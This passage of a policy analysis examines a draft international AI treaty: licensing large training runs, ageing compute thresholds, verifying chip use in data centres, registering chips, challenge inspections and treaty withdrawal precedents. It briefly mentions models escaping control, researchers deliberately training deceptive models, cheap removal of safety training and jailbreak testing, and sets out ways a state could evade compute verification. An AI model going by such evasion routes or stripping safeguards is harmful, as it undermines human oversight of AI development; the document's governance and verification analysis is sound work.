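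A licence should cover one training run at one site, up to a stated number of FLOP and until a stated date. Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so MIRI's draft sensibly provides for a set of small changes approved in advance, which the developer reports when it makes them. Any other change would need a new decision.

Monitoring has to be fast, because even large runs can be short. The Canadian run would pass another 10²⁴ FLOP roughly every 35 hours. The licence could require the company to pause training at each of these points, save a copy of the partly trained model and let evaluators test it. A draft federal bill by the AI company Anthropic, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. That would be too slow here, because the Canadian run could pass two more stopping points in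 that time.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a stop that leaves 20,000 chips idle costs $960,000 a day. Thorough tests for dangerous abilities can take weeks, so the authority would probably use quick automated tests at most stops and reserve the longer ones for the end. The company could use the chips to run existing models during a stop.

Proposals differ on who should be able to suspend work. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can pause a run until it considers the run safe, with no time limit. Under the draft from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the law, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to threaten, in the near future, more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. A government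 may also have other powers to stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and resumed on 1 July.

A high standard of proof makes more sense for a model that customers already rely on than for one still in training. A developer can resume a paused training run from its last saved copy and lose little except time. The authority could therefore have the power to pause a run for 14 days on reasonable suspicion, but would need the appeal body's consent to extend the pause.

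That body should include engineers as well as lawyers and be able to examine secret evidence. A pause should stay in force during an appeal, since a training run could otherwise finish before the hearing. Other Parties should also be able to appeal, because a company will challenge a refusal, but only another government is likely to object that Canada has licensed something it should not have.

### One licensor or many

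*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving licensing to national regulators. An International AI Organization would certify states, not firms or projects, for meeting common standards of oversight. States would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this to civil aviation and shipping. In aviation, an international body audits how well each state supervises safety, while national authorities license pilots and airlines.

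National licensing has practical advantages. A company's code and data stay with its own government, and the licensing authority can use domestic courts and police. It also divides applications among national authorities. If the threshold falls every year, applications will rise, and a single agency might become a bottleneck.

The proposal's weakness is that a government may favour its own companies. The international body would see the overall quality of a country's oversight, but might learn of a reckless licence only after the training run had ended. The penalty is also hard to use. If a country lost certification because of one regulator's failings, all its AI exporters would suffer, and few states could afford to block a wide range of American or Chinese goods. Customs officers would have trouble telling whether uncertified AI had been used to develop or make a car or a medicine. The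 proposal deals with civilian AI, so a treaty that copied it unchanged would leave military AI training outside the framework.

An international licensor would apply one standard and could see every large training run in advance. But states would have to show it their most valuable commercial secrets, and whoever controlled it could hold back competitors. This second risk is clear in MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes.

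Under the model clause, national authorities handle the smaller runs, which are numerous and less dangerous, and the Agency handles the largest. They would all need the same definition of a covered run, which most countries do not have now. If a national authority lost its certification, the Agency could take over its applications so that one bad regulator would not shut down a country's whole industry.

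### Which exceptions to allow

The five limits from the Chemical Weapons Convention and other treaties give different results for the exceptions that AI developers are likely to want.

| Candidate | Purpose | Quantity | Place | Time | Reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | Any | Below the threshold | Anywhere | No limit | None | No licence needed |
| Safety research | Easy to claim | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared facility | Delete within 12 months | 30 days ahead | Allowed |
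| Medical and other narrow systems | Testable if the task is specific | 10²⁵ FLOP | Declared facility | Renewal after three years | 30 days ahead | Allowed for listed tasks |
| Modification of existing models | Hard to judge | 10²² FLOP of new computation | Anywhere | Any 12 months | None | Allowed |
| Military use | Secret | States would resist a figure | Often secret | No natural end | States would resist it | No exception |

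Annex A should list narrow systems by task, not by field. An inspector can check the output of a model listed for "finding tumours in X-ray images", but "medicine" is too broad to test. A narrow model can still be dangerous. One that designs proteins might help develop a vaccine or a toxin. A drafter who worries about biological weapons as well as superintelligence should leave it off the list, so that it needs a licence.

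Safety researchers sometimes have to build the thing they are worried about. They might train a model to deceive its users to see whether their tests detect the deception. The purpose is genuine, but a company could describe almost any training experiment as safety research. Exception (b) therefore relies mainly on its limits on size and place. Deletion is much harder to verify than those limits, because a copy of a model fits on a few storage drives.

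Existing models are the hardest case. If paragraph 4 applied without an exception, a hospital that adjusted a large public model for an hour would need a licence, because the total would include the model's original training. The Sanders-Casar bill would have a similar effect during its pause, when nobody could fine-tune a covered system. By contrast, European Commission guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would allow changes of up to 10²⁵ FLOP.

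Exception (c) is far stricter than the guidelines, but a hundred unconnected developers could still each add 10²² FLOP to a public model in turn and together reach 10²⁴. Removing a model's safety training also takes so little computation that no practical FLOP limit would prevent it. The licence for the original model therefore has to specify whether the developer may publish its parameters.

Governments will press hardest for a military exception, and the EU's AI Act has one. Such an exception would defeat the purpose of a treaty, because the most worrying secret project is likely to be run by a government. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's safeguards agreement shows the risk of a military exception with no ceiling. A workable concession would let a defence ministry hide a model's purpose and data from foreign inspectors if it reported the site and size of the training run and let the Agency confirm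 them. But the Agency could not review such a run for dangerous abilities, so other Parties might want a lower ceiling for it.

### How a threshold ages

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a constant factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a training run of *C* FLOP then achieves what took *C* × *r*ᵗ FLOP at the start. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an initial run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if *r* is 3, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if *r* is 6.

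MIRI's draft uses the factor of 3, citing Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals a factor of 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| Yearly gain | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after three years | Threshold that would then catch the original capability |
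|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

Even this range understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, before the recent advances in training models to reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, compared models across many tests and got higher estimates. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the past gain depended on scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, a threshold of 10²² FLOP may go out of date more slowly than one of 10²⁶.

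Progress is also uneven. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An annual formula can't account for such a jump in advance, so paragraph 5 lets the Agency act at once. The 30-day limit also comes from that draft.

Existing laws and proposals differ on who should update the threshold. Forethought would leave it to its international project, and the Sanders-Casar bill would have a cabinet secretary do it each year. The EU lets the Commission amend the threshold unless the Parliament or the member governments object. All of these depend on somebody acting, and any government with a promising AI industry has a reason to delay. Paragraph 5 therefore lowers the threshold automatically unless governments block the reduction with two-thirds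 of the votes.

The default may prove too strict, because a treaty that restricted large runs might itself slow research, and an automatic cut would then burden more developers every year for little benefit. But the Council could correct an unnecessary cut later, whereas it could not undo the training of a dangerous model.

The floor of 10²² FLOP keeps the clause from applying to ordinary users, but it also limits how long the clause will work. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need only 10²² in a little over four years. At a factor of 6, this would take about two and a half years. After that, the Parties would have to restrict research, monitor small groups of chips or accept that the capability had spread. MIRI chooses restrictions on research, partly because it regards monitoring consumers' computers as morally undesirable.

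### The dispute over compute thresholds

Compute thresholds face other objections besides ageing. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so existing thresholds are likely to fail. Three techniques illustrate this objection.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or part of one). Training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the threshold. Paragraph 4 also counts the computation the teacher uses to produce the answers, but for a teacher with 100 billion parameters that would add only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The threshold would therefore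 miss almost all distillation of this kind. But distillation mainly spreads abilities that a teacher already has, so a clause that prevented the training of dangerous teachers would still achieve a good deal.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever worked. It can greatly change a model's abilities while adding modestly to the total training computation. MIRI's draft estimates that training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which a developer might describe as using the model, not training it. Paragraph 4 is meant to prevent this by counting computation that generates training data.

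Computation at the time of use is the most serious gap. A developer can run a finished model on a problem for hours, or run it a hundred times and keep the best result, without adding to the training total. MIRI acknowledges that its draft relies on large training runs remaining necessary, and that reasoning models are an early sign that this is changing.

Supporters of thresholds reply that nothing better can be measured before training. MIRI would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but says nobody can confidently predict these. Trump's executive order does use a capability test, a classified benchmark of hacking skills described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. This is possible because the order's scheme applies to models that already exist. Testing at that stage can delay a release, but the developer already has the model, and somebody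 may steal it.

A clause could instead regulate developers by size. Anthropic's policy framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt small firms, but a treaty could not rely on the revenue test, because secret government laboratories have no revenue.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler see training compute as the best available filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not as a sufficient basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. Filtering is the better use of the number. In the model clause, FLOP determine who must apply, and the tests at each stopping point determine whether a run may continue. The licence needs a separate condition for computation used to run the trained model, such as a cap on how much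 the developer may apply to a single task until evaluators have tested the model at that level.

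## Checking for unlicensed AI training

Suppose the Canadian company in the licensing example gets its licence and starts training its model on 20,000 chips. Inspectors who visit its data centre see racks that look the same whether the chips are training the licensed model, training another one or answering customers' questions. Another company that never applied for a licence may be training a model in a building that the inspectors don't know about. Checking declared data centres and finding undeclared ones require different tools.

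*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work further, into four checks. In known data centres, inspectors have to confirm that the operator has described its work truthfully, that the rules allow this work, and that the chips are not doing anything else. They also have to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so all four have to work.

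### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors could start by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could begin immediately. To learn what the chips are being used for, inspectors would need some of the other methods the two papers describe.

| Method | What it observes | What the inspector learns | Readiness in 2024–25 |
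|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Chips and cables | Equipment and layout, but not the work | Usable at once |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | How much data can pass between groups | Very little, since nobody has to show any code | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Power and heat sensors | Electricity use and temperature | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Analysis unsolved; sensors needed in large numbers |
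| Re-running samples of the work | Saved models, data and code | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possibly a great deal, unless a secure device does the analysis | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in the chips | The chip's own record of its work | A signed statement of what the chip ran | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |

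Limiting the connections between chips is attractive because it reveals little. With present methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such a group could send text to customers but could not efficiently join a large training run.

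The right group size depends on the treaty's threshold. A group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, so MIRI's draft treaty would need smaller groups than a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶. The method also works less well for reinforcement learning, because a model generating attempts looks much like one in ordinary use.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

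Another approach works like a financial audit. The operator declares every job, and inspectors use power readings to estimate the chips' total computing. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can tolerate more error when the threshold is higher. Suppose they can explain 95% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month those chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so 360,000 remain unexplained. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 280,000. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same unexplained share would take about 65 years to add up to a violation.

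Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small violations could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. They designed their methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A drafter therefore can't assume that these methods would enforce that limit, even once they work as intended.

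The audit also depends on honest declarations. To check one, an inspector could choose a random stretch of a training run, start from the model saved at its beginning, and repeat the computation. The result should be close to the next saved model. The stopping points in a licence would supply some of these saved models. A dishonest operator might forge records, so inspectors would also need tests for forgery.

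Inspectors can re-run the work only if the company hands over its most valuable property. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a jointly secured computing centre, where the inspecting side would supply and guard the chips and the inspected side would control the building and everything that leaves it. The centre might release only a "pass" or "fail" result. Scher and Thiergart call a centre that both sides trust "a tall order", and rival governments would probably argue over every component.

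### Research in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing that dependence on trusted equipment by having inspectors record a timestamped hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not display the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. This would test whether the declaration was true and complete for that site, but inspectors would still need another method to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

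Other researchers are trying to recognise training from electrical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, during training, ordinary model use and non-AI work. Some recordings contain training hidden within work declared as serving customers. Such tests are much more relevant to a treaty than tests on honest users, but a real data centre contains thousands of chips, often of several types.

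*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody had systematically tested whether software can classify chips' work when operators deliberately disguise it. The software is also less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, so a suspicious reading would justify more questions but would not prove a breach.

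### Making chips report on themselves

Chips could in principle keep their own records. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, and that software could make the chip log its work and sign the log. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, to test AI safety confidentially.

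A pilot between cooperating partners is a much easier test than a treaty between rivals. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate security device attached to each chip would avoid some of that cost. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be ready for installation on existing chips in less than two years. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cited a longer estimate for mechanisms inside the chip: two to five years for protection against a capable state that feared the consequences of getting caught. It reported no known significant progress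 since that estimate.

Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off. This would help enforce a treaty, but a rival that gained control of the switch could shut down AI services used by hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

MIRI's draft is designed to apply before these technologies are ready. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This gives operators a strong reason to cooperate. However, the draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sites sensitive for national security. Automated monitoring is the less mature method, so the checks might be weakest at military data centres, where other parties would have most reason to worry.

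### Registering chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend following AI chips through their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and several small data centres may be able to train a model together.

Article V of MIRI's draft requires any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The rule counts chips as one set if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or are used together on a task, so an owner cannot avoid it by listing one cluster as several smaller ones.

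Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must give the technical body a register of these clusters. It lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States then have to:

- update the register at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval
- treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction
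- bring chips together in fewer places if the technical body cannot monitor them all

Owners keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, while a university with 50 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's own timetable for finding clusters. Under that timetable, governments are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the second year. A government could therefore search honestly, miss the deadline and be in breach. Separate deadlines for each size would solve this, although according to the draft, stages also give states more opportunities to hide chips. A drafter could keep the 120-day deadline for clusters that a government operates or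 already knows about, and allow longer for those it still has to find.

### Following new chips from the factory

Article VI extends monitoring to production. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit annual production to prevent a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

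This is one of the most practical parts of the draft because inspectors could learn a great deal from a few dozen factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. China's emerging domestic supply chain is harder for outsiders to observe, so its factories would need closer attention.

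Production monitoring does little about chips already sold, so inspectors would compare manufacturers' sales records with the registers. Suppose the records list 2 million H100s for a country, and its register and destruction certificates account for 98% of them. The missing 40,000 could together complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors faced the same difficulty with South Africa's uranium accounts.

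Some of the missing chips would be in small offices or on scrap heaps, but others might not. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill ten data centres of 10,000 chips each. Investigators would have to look at black markets and repair shops as well as official sales, and the Chinese government would need a reason to help them.

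### Looking for undeclared sites

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Sites of that size usually have substations, large buildings and waste heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings and measure the heat. Inspectors could then visit places with unexplained electricity use, and perhaps also aluminium smelters and other plants that normally use a lot of power, to check what the electricity is used for.

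The draft gives its authors' judgement of how easily governments could find sites of different sizes:

- Sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find.
- Those with 10,000 would probably also be relatively easy.
- At 1,000, the authors are unsure.
- Below 100, finding them might become quite difficult.

Nobody has tested these estimates against a state that was trying to hide a site. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think a determined state could get around satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings, so they class these tools as supplements to stronger methods.

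They place more weight on people. The technical papers list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project would choose its staff more carefully and might need fewer people, especially if AI systems took over some of the engineering. It would still depend on many people keeping quiet.

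MIRI's draft treaty bans retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a breach, and requires states to offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues add that staff could meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence one of them unnoticed. These measures need little new technology. But a government running a secret project could break the promise not to retaliate along with the rest of the treaty, and asylum helps only people who can leave the country.

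### Challenge inspections

Tips and satellite images are of limited use without access to the building. Under Article X of the draft, any party may request a challenge inspection on the basis of credible information. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A day may be long enough to delete files, but it would be much harder to remove thousands of chips while the site is being watched.

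The approval rule could defeat the procedure. The Council must approve an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The inspected state must also accept the inspectors, which gives it another way to delay.

The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reverses the convention's default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that default and exclude the accused state from the vote. With only two Council members, the accuser would then decide alone, so the treaty would also need more Council members or an independent panel to reject abusive requests.

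The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. That is enough to follow up good intelligence but not nearly enough to search every large building in the United States or China. The two governments would also run their own intelligence operations, and all parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means.

### How the threshold determines what inspectors must find

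The size of the site that inspectors need to find follows from the compute threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chip achieves half its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The time for a training run is then

time in seconds = *C* / (*N* × 10¹⁵)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP and *N* is the number of chips.

MIRI's draft allows at most 16 H100s outside declared facilities. These would take about 7 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a training run needs approval, and 2 years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the draft bans it. Ten thousand H100s would take about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over 3 years to reach 10²⁷, the threshold in Forethought's plan.

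The same formula gives the number of chips a secret project would need to finish by a certain date. The last column below applies the draft's judgements to the number needed for a 90-day run.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year | How easily governments might find the 90-day site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 32 | Uncertain at best |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 320 | Uncertain |
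| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 3,200 | Probably relatively easy |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 32,000 | Easy |

MIRI's draft sets its training threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the 10²⁷ in Forethought's plan, so inspectors would have to look for sites a thousand times smaller. Satellites and electricity records might expose most violations of the higher threshold. But the chips for a 90-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP would draw about 91 kilowatts, less than many commercial buildings use, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants.

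Even if inspectors can easily enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it may not be better than a lower one, because it would not stop someone from training a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Drafters have to weigh the danger of the runs they would allow against the chance of missing the runs they would ban. A very low threshold may also cover so many small users that inspectors have less time for serious cases.

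The training threshold and the limit on undeclared clusters have to change together. After two annual cuts, the threshold in the model clause would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which 14 or 15 H100s could reach in 90 days. Someone could then break the training rule without owning enough chips to appear in a register modelled on MIRI's. The draft lets its technical body lower the limit and suggests that 8 H100-equivalents might become necessary. A limit that low would be even harder to enforce and would affect more laboratories and small firms.

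### What remains hard to check

The table is based on the assumption that a secret project uses one site, but a project could instead use distributed training, in which chips in several places work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Parties therefore need to estimate both the total number of unregistered chips in a country and the size of the largest site it could hide.

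The restrictions on research in MIRI's draft are harder to check than its limits on computation, because developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a group small enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some relevant training. Following these larger groups would be very intrusive and would still miss someone with a new idea who had never worked in the field.

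Delay also makes the task harder. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, and each year's sales add to the stock that authorities would have to trace under a later treaty. According to the draft, they would probably never find every loose chip. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a site with a given computing capacity uses less power and is harder to detect. Governments that are not ready to limit training could still begin recording chip sales and serial numbers now.

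Secrecy may be the hardest of these limits to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections that reveal too much, and a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models alongside military work. A register of sites is easier to accept, and there is a precedent in the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear bases were. Checks on what the chips are doing expose much more. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not yet ready. A treaty signed soon would therefore have its most intrusive inspections in its first years, when the parties would have the least reason to trust one another.

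## Breach, withdrawal and expiry

When an arms control cap ends, each party still has the weapons the cap allowed, as the United States and Russia did when New START expired. A party that has obeyed an exclusive-commitment clause has no capability outside the framework, so it has to start again from nothing if the framework fails or is seized by another party.

How much a seizure matters depends on how quickly the seizer can use what it took and how long the others need to rebuild. By Baruch's 1946 estimates, a state that seized an atomic plant might have a bomb within a year, while a state starting from nothing might need several years. The gap could be harder to close for AI, because a seized data centre is ready to use at once. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in the eight other founding countries. If those eight had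 equal shares, each would have about 6%, and an American government that took over the sites on its soil would have eight times as much as any of them. Germany, for example, could take over its own 6%, but it would need new buildings and scarce chips to catch up.

Lawful withdrawal poses a milder form of the same problem, because a state that leaves may get a head start on those that stay. The size of that head start depends largely on the notice clause.

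### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty was a cap, since each country kept its own fleet. But Article III, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), also barred new capital ships, the largest warships, except for listed replacements. A country could normally replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and with some exceptions none could start a replacement before November 1931. In a later treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties gave up most of their replacement rights for 1931 to 1936.

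Article XXIII kept the 1922 treaty in force until 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a party had to give notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. A party did not need a reason to give notice, and a single notice ended the treaty for all five parties.

Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The text of the notice, in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), confirms that the treaty would end after 31 December 1936. The treaty was less than 13 years old when Japan gave notice, although Finke puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period.

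Japan objected to the ratio between the fleets, which allowed it 315,000 tons of replacement capital ships against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that all had refused. He also promised that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy.

Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, expressed regret at Japan's notice in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but acknowledged that Japan, like any nation, had the right not to renew a treaty. An American telegram published by the US State Department advised against criticizing Japan for using a legal right, and distinguished this from Japan's violation of the Nine Power Treaty, a separate 1922 agreement on China. Hull also sent the other powers certified copies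 of the notice with the date of receipt, which put the start of the two years beyond dispute.

The notice period worked reasonably well because battleships took even longer to build, so a party that obeyed until the last day could not surprise the others with a new one the following month. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended, and the first of them entered service in late 1940. Japan started the *Yamato* in November 1937 and finished it in December 1941.

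The treaty also let a party at war suspend most of its obligations, but not Article XVII, which barred it from using warships that its yards were building for another power. Britain had seized two Ottoman battleships from its own yards in 1914. Drafters of a shared framework should likewise prevent parties from suspending protections for each other's property, because those protections are needed most when relations have broken down.

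### "Extraordinary events"

Many later treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, during the dispute over its plutonium declaration, and suspended the notice before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Article X requires three months' notice (Finke's survey gives six). North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of the notice period in 1993 and could leave almost at once.

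Many parties do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States considers it in violation of the treaty. Published counts of the parties are still either 190 or 191, depending on whether they include North Korea. A sentence stating that a suspended notice lapses would have removed one of the arguments, but it would not have kept North Korea in the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions regardless of the country's legal status.

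The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He argued that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states with missiles, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. During the earlier dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington had threatened to rely on a Soviet breach, but it did not need a breach to give notice in 2001.

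Neither exit clause provided a way to test whether the stated reason justified withdrawal. A drafter who wants a real test has to name someone other than the departing state to apply it, and few powerful governments would accept that.

| Treaty or proposal | Earliest exit | Notice | Reason required | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | End of 1936 | 2 years | No | Japan |
| 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | 3 months | Yes | North Korea (disputed) |
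| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Any time | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | Any time, but not during an armed conflict | 12 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement | Notice after 3 years | 1 year | No | United States, twice |
| MIRI's draft | Any time | 12 months, and the state loses its large AI chip clusters | Yes | Not in force |
| Finke's proposal | Any time | 4 months | Yes | Not in force |

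### Ending a limit on AI

Parties to a treaty that limits AI until it is safe to continue need a way to decide when that is. Finke compared nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets specific criteria for ending it. Some have an expiry date, and most have rules for parties that want to leave early. This is not very surprising, since several of these treaties were meant to be permanent. A ban on biological weapons, for example, is not meant to end once such weapons become safe.

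Finke recommends a five-year agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit the computation used to train an AI model. During those years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke bases the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding restrictions to a protocol two years later. Finke would instead impose the restrictions immediately and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

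The conditions are hard to write now. Finke, for example, considers requiring a model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a study he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an attack that worked in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed its limit too early. Counting accidents would not work well either, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage them.

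Under Finke's proposal, if the parties cannot agree on conditions at the five-year mark, they may agree to extend the treaty for two years or end it. Finke does not specify what happens if they cannot agree on either. If the treaty then expires, one government that wants to resume training can reject every proposal and wait. Developers who expected this could stockpile chips and data for the day the limit ended. A safer default would keep the limit for another two years unless two-thirds of the parties voted to end it. Some governments would then be more reluctant to sign, so the right to withdraw would matter more.

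### Is four months the right notice period?

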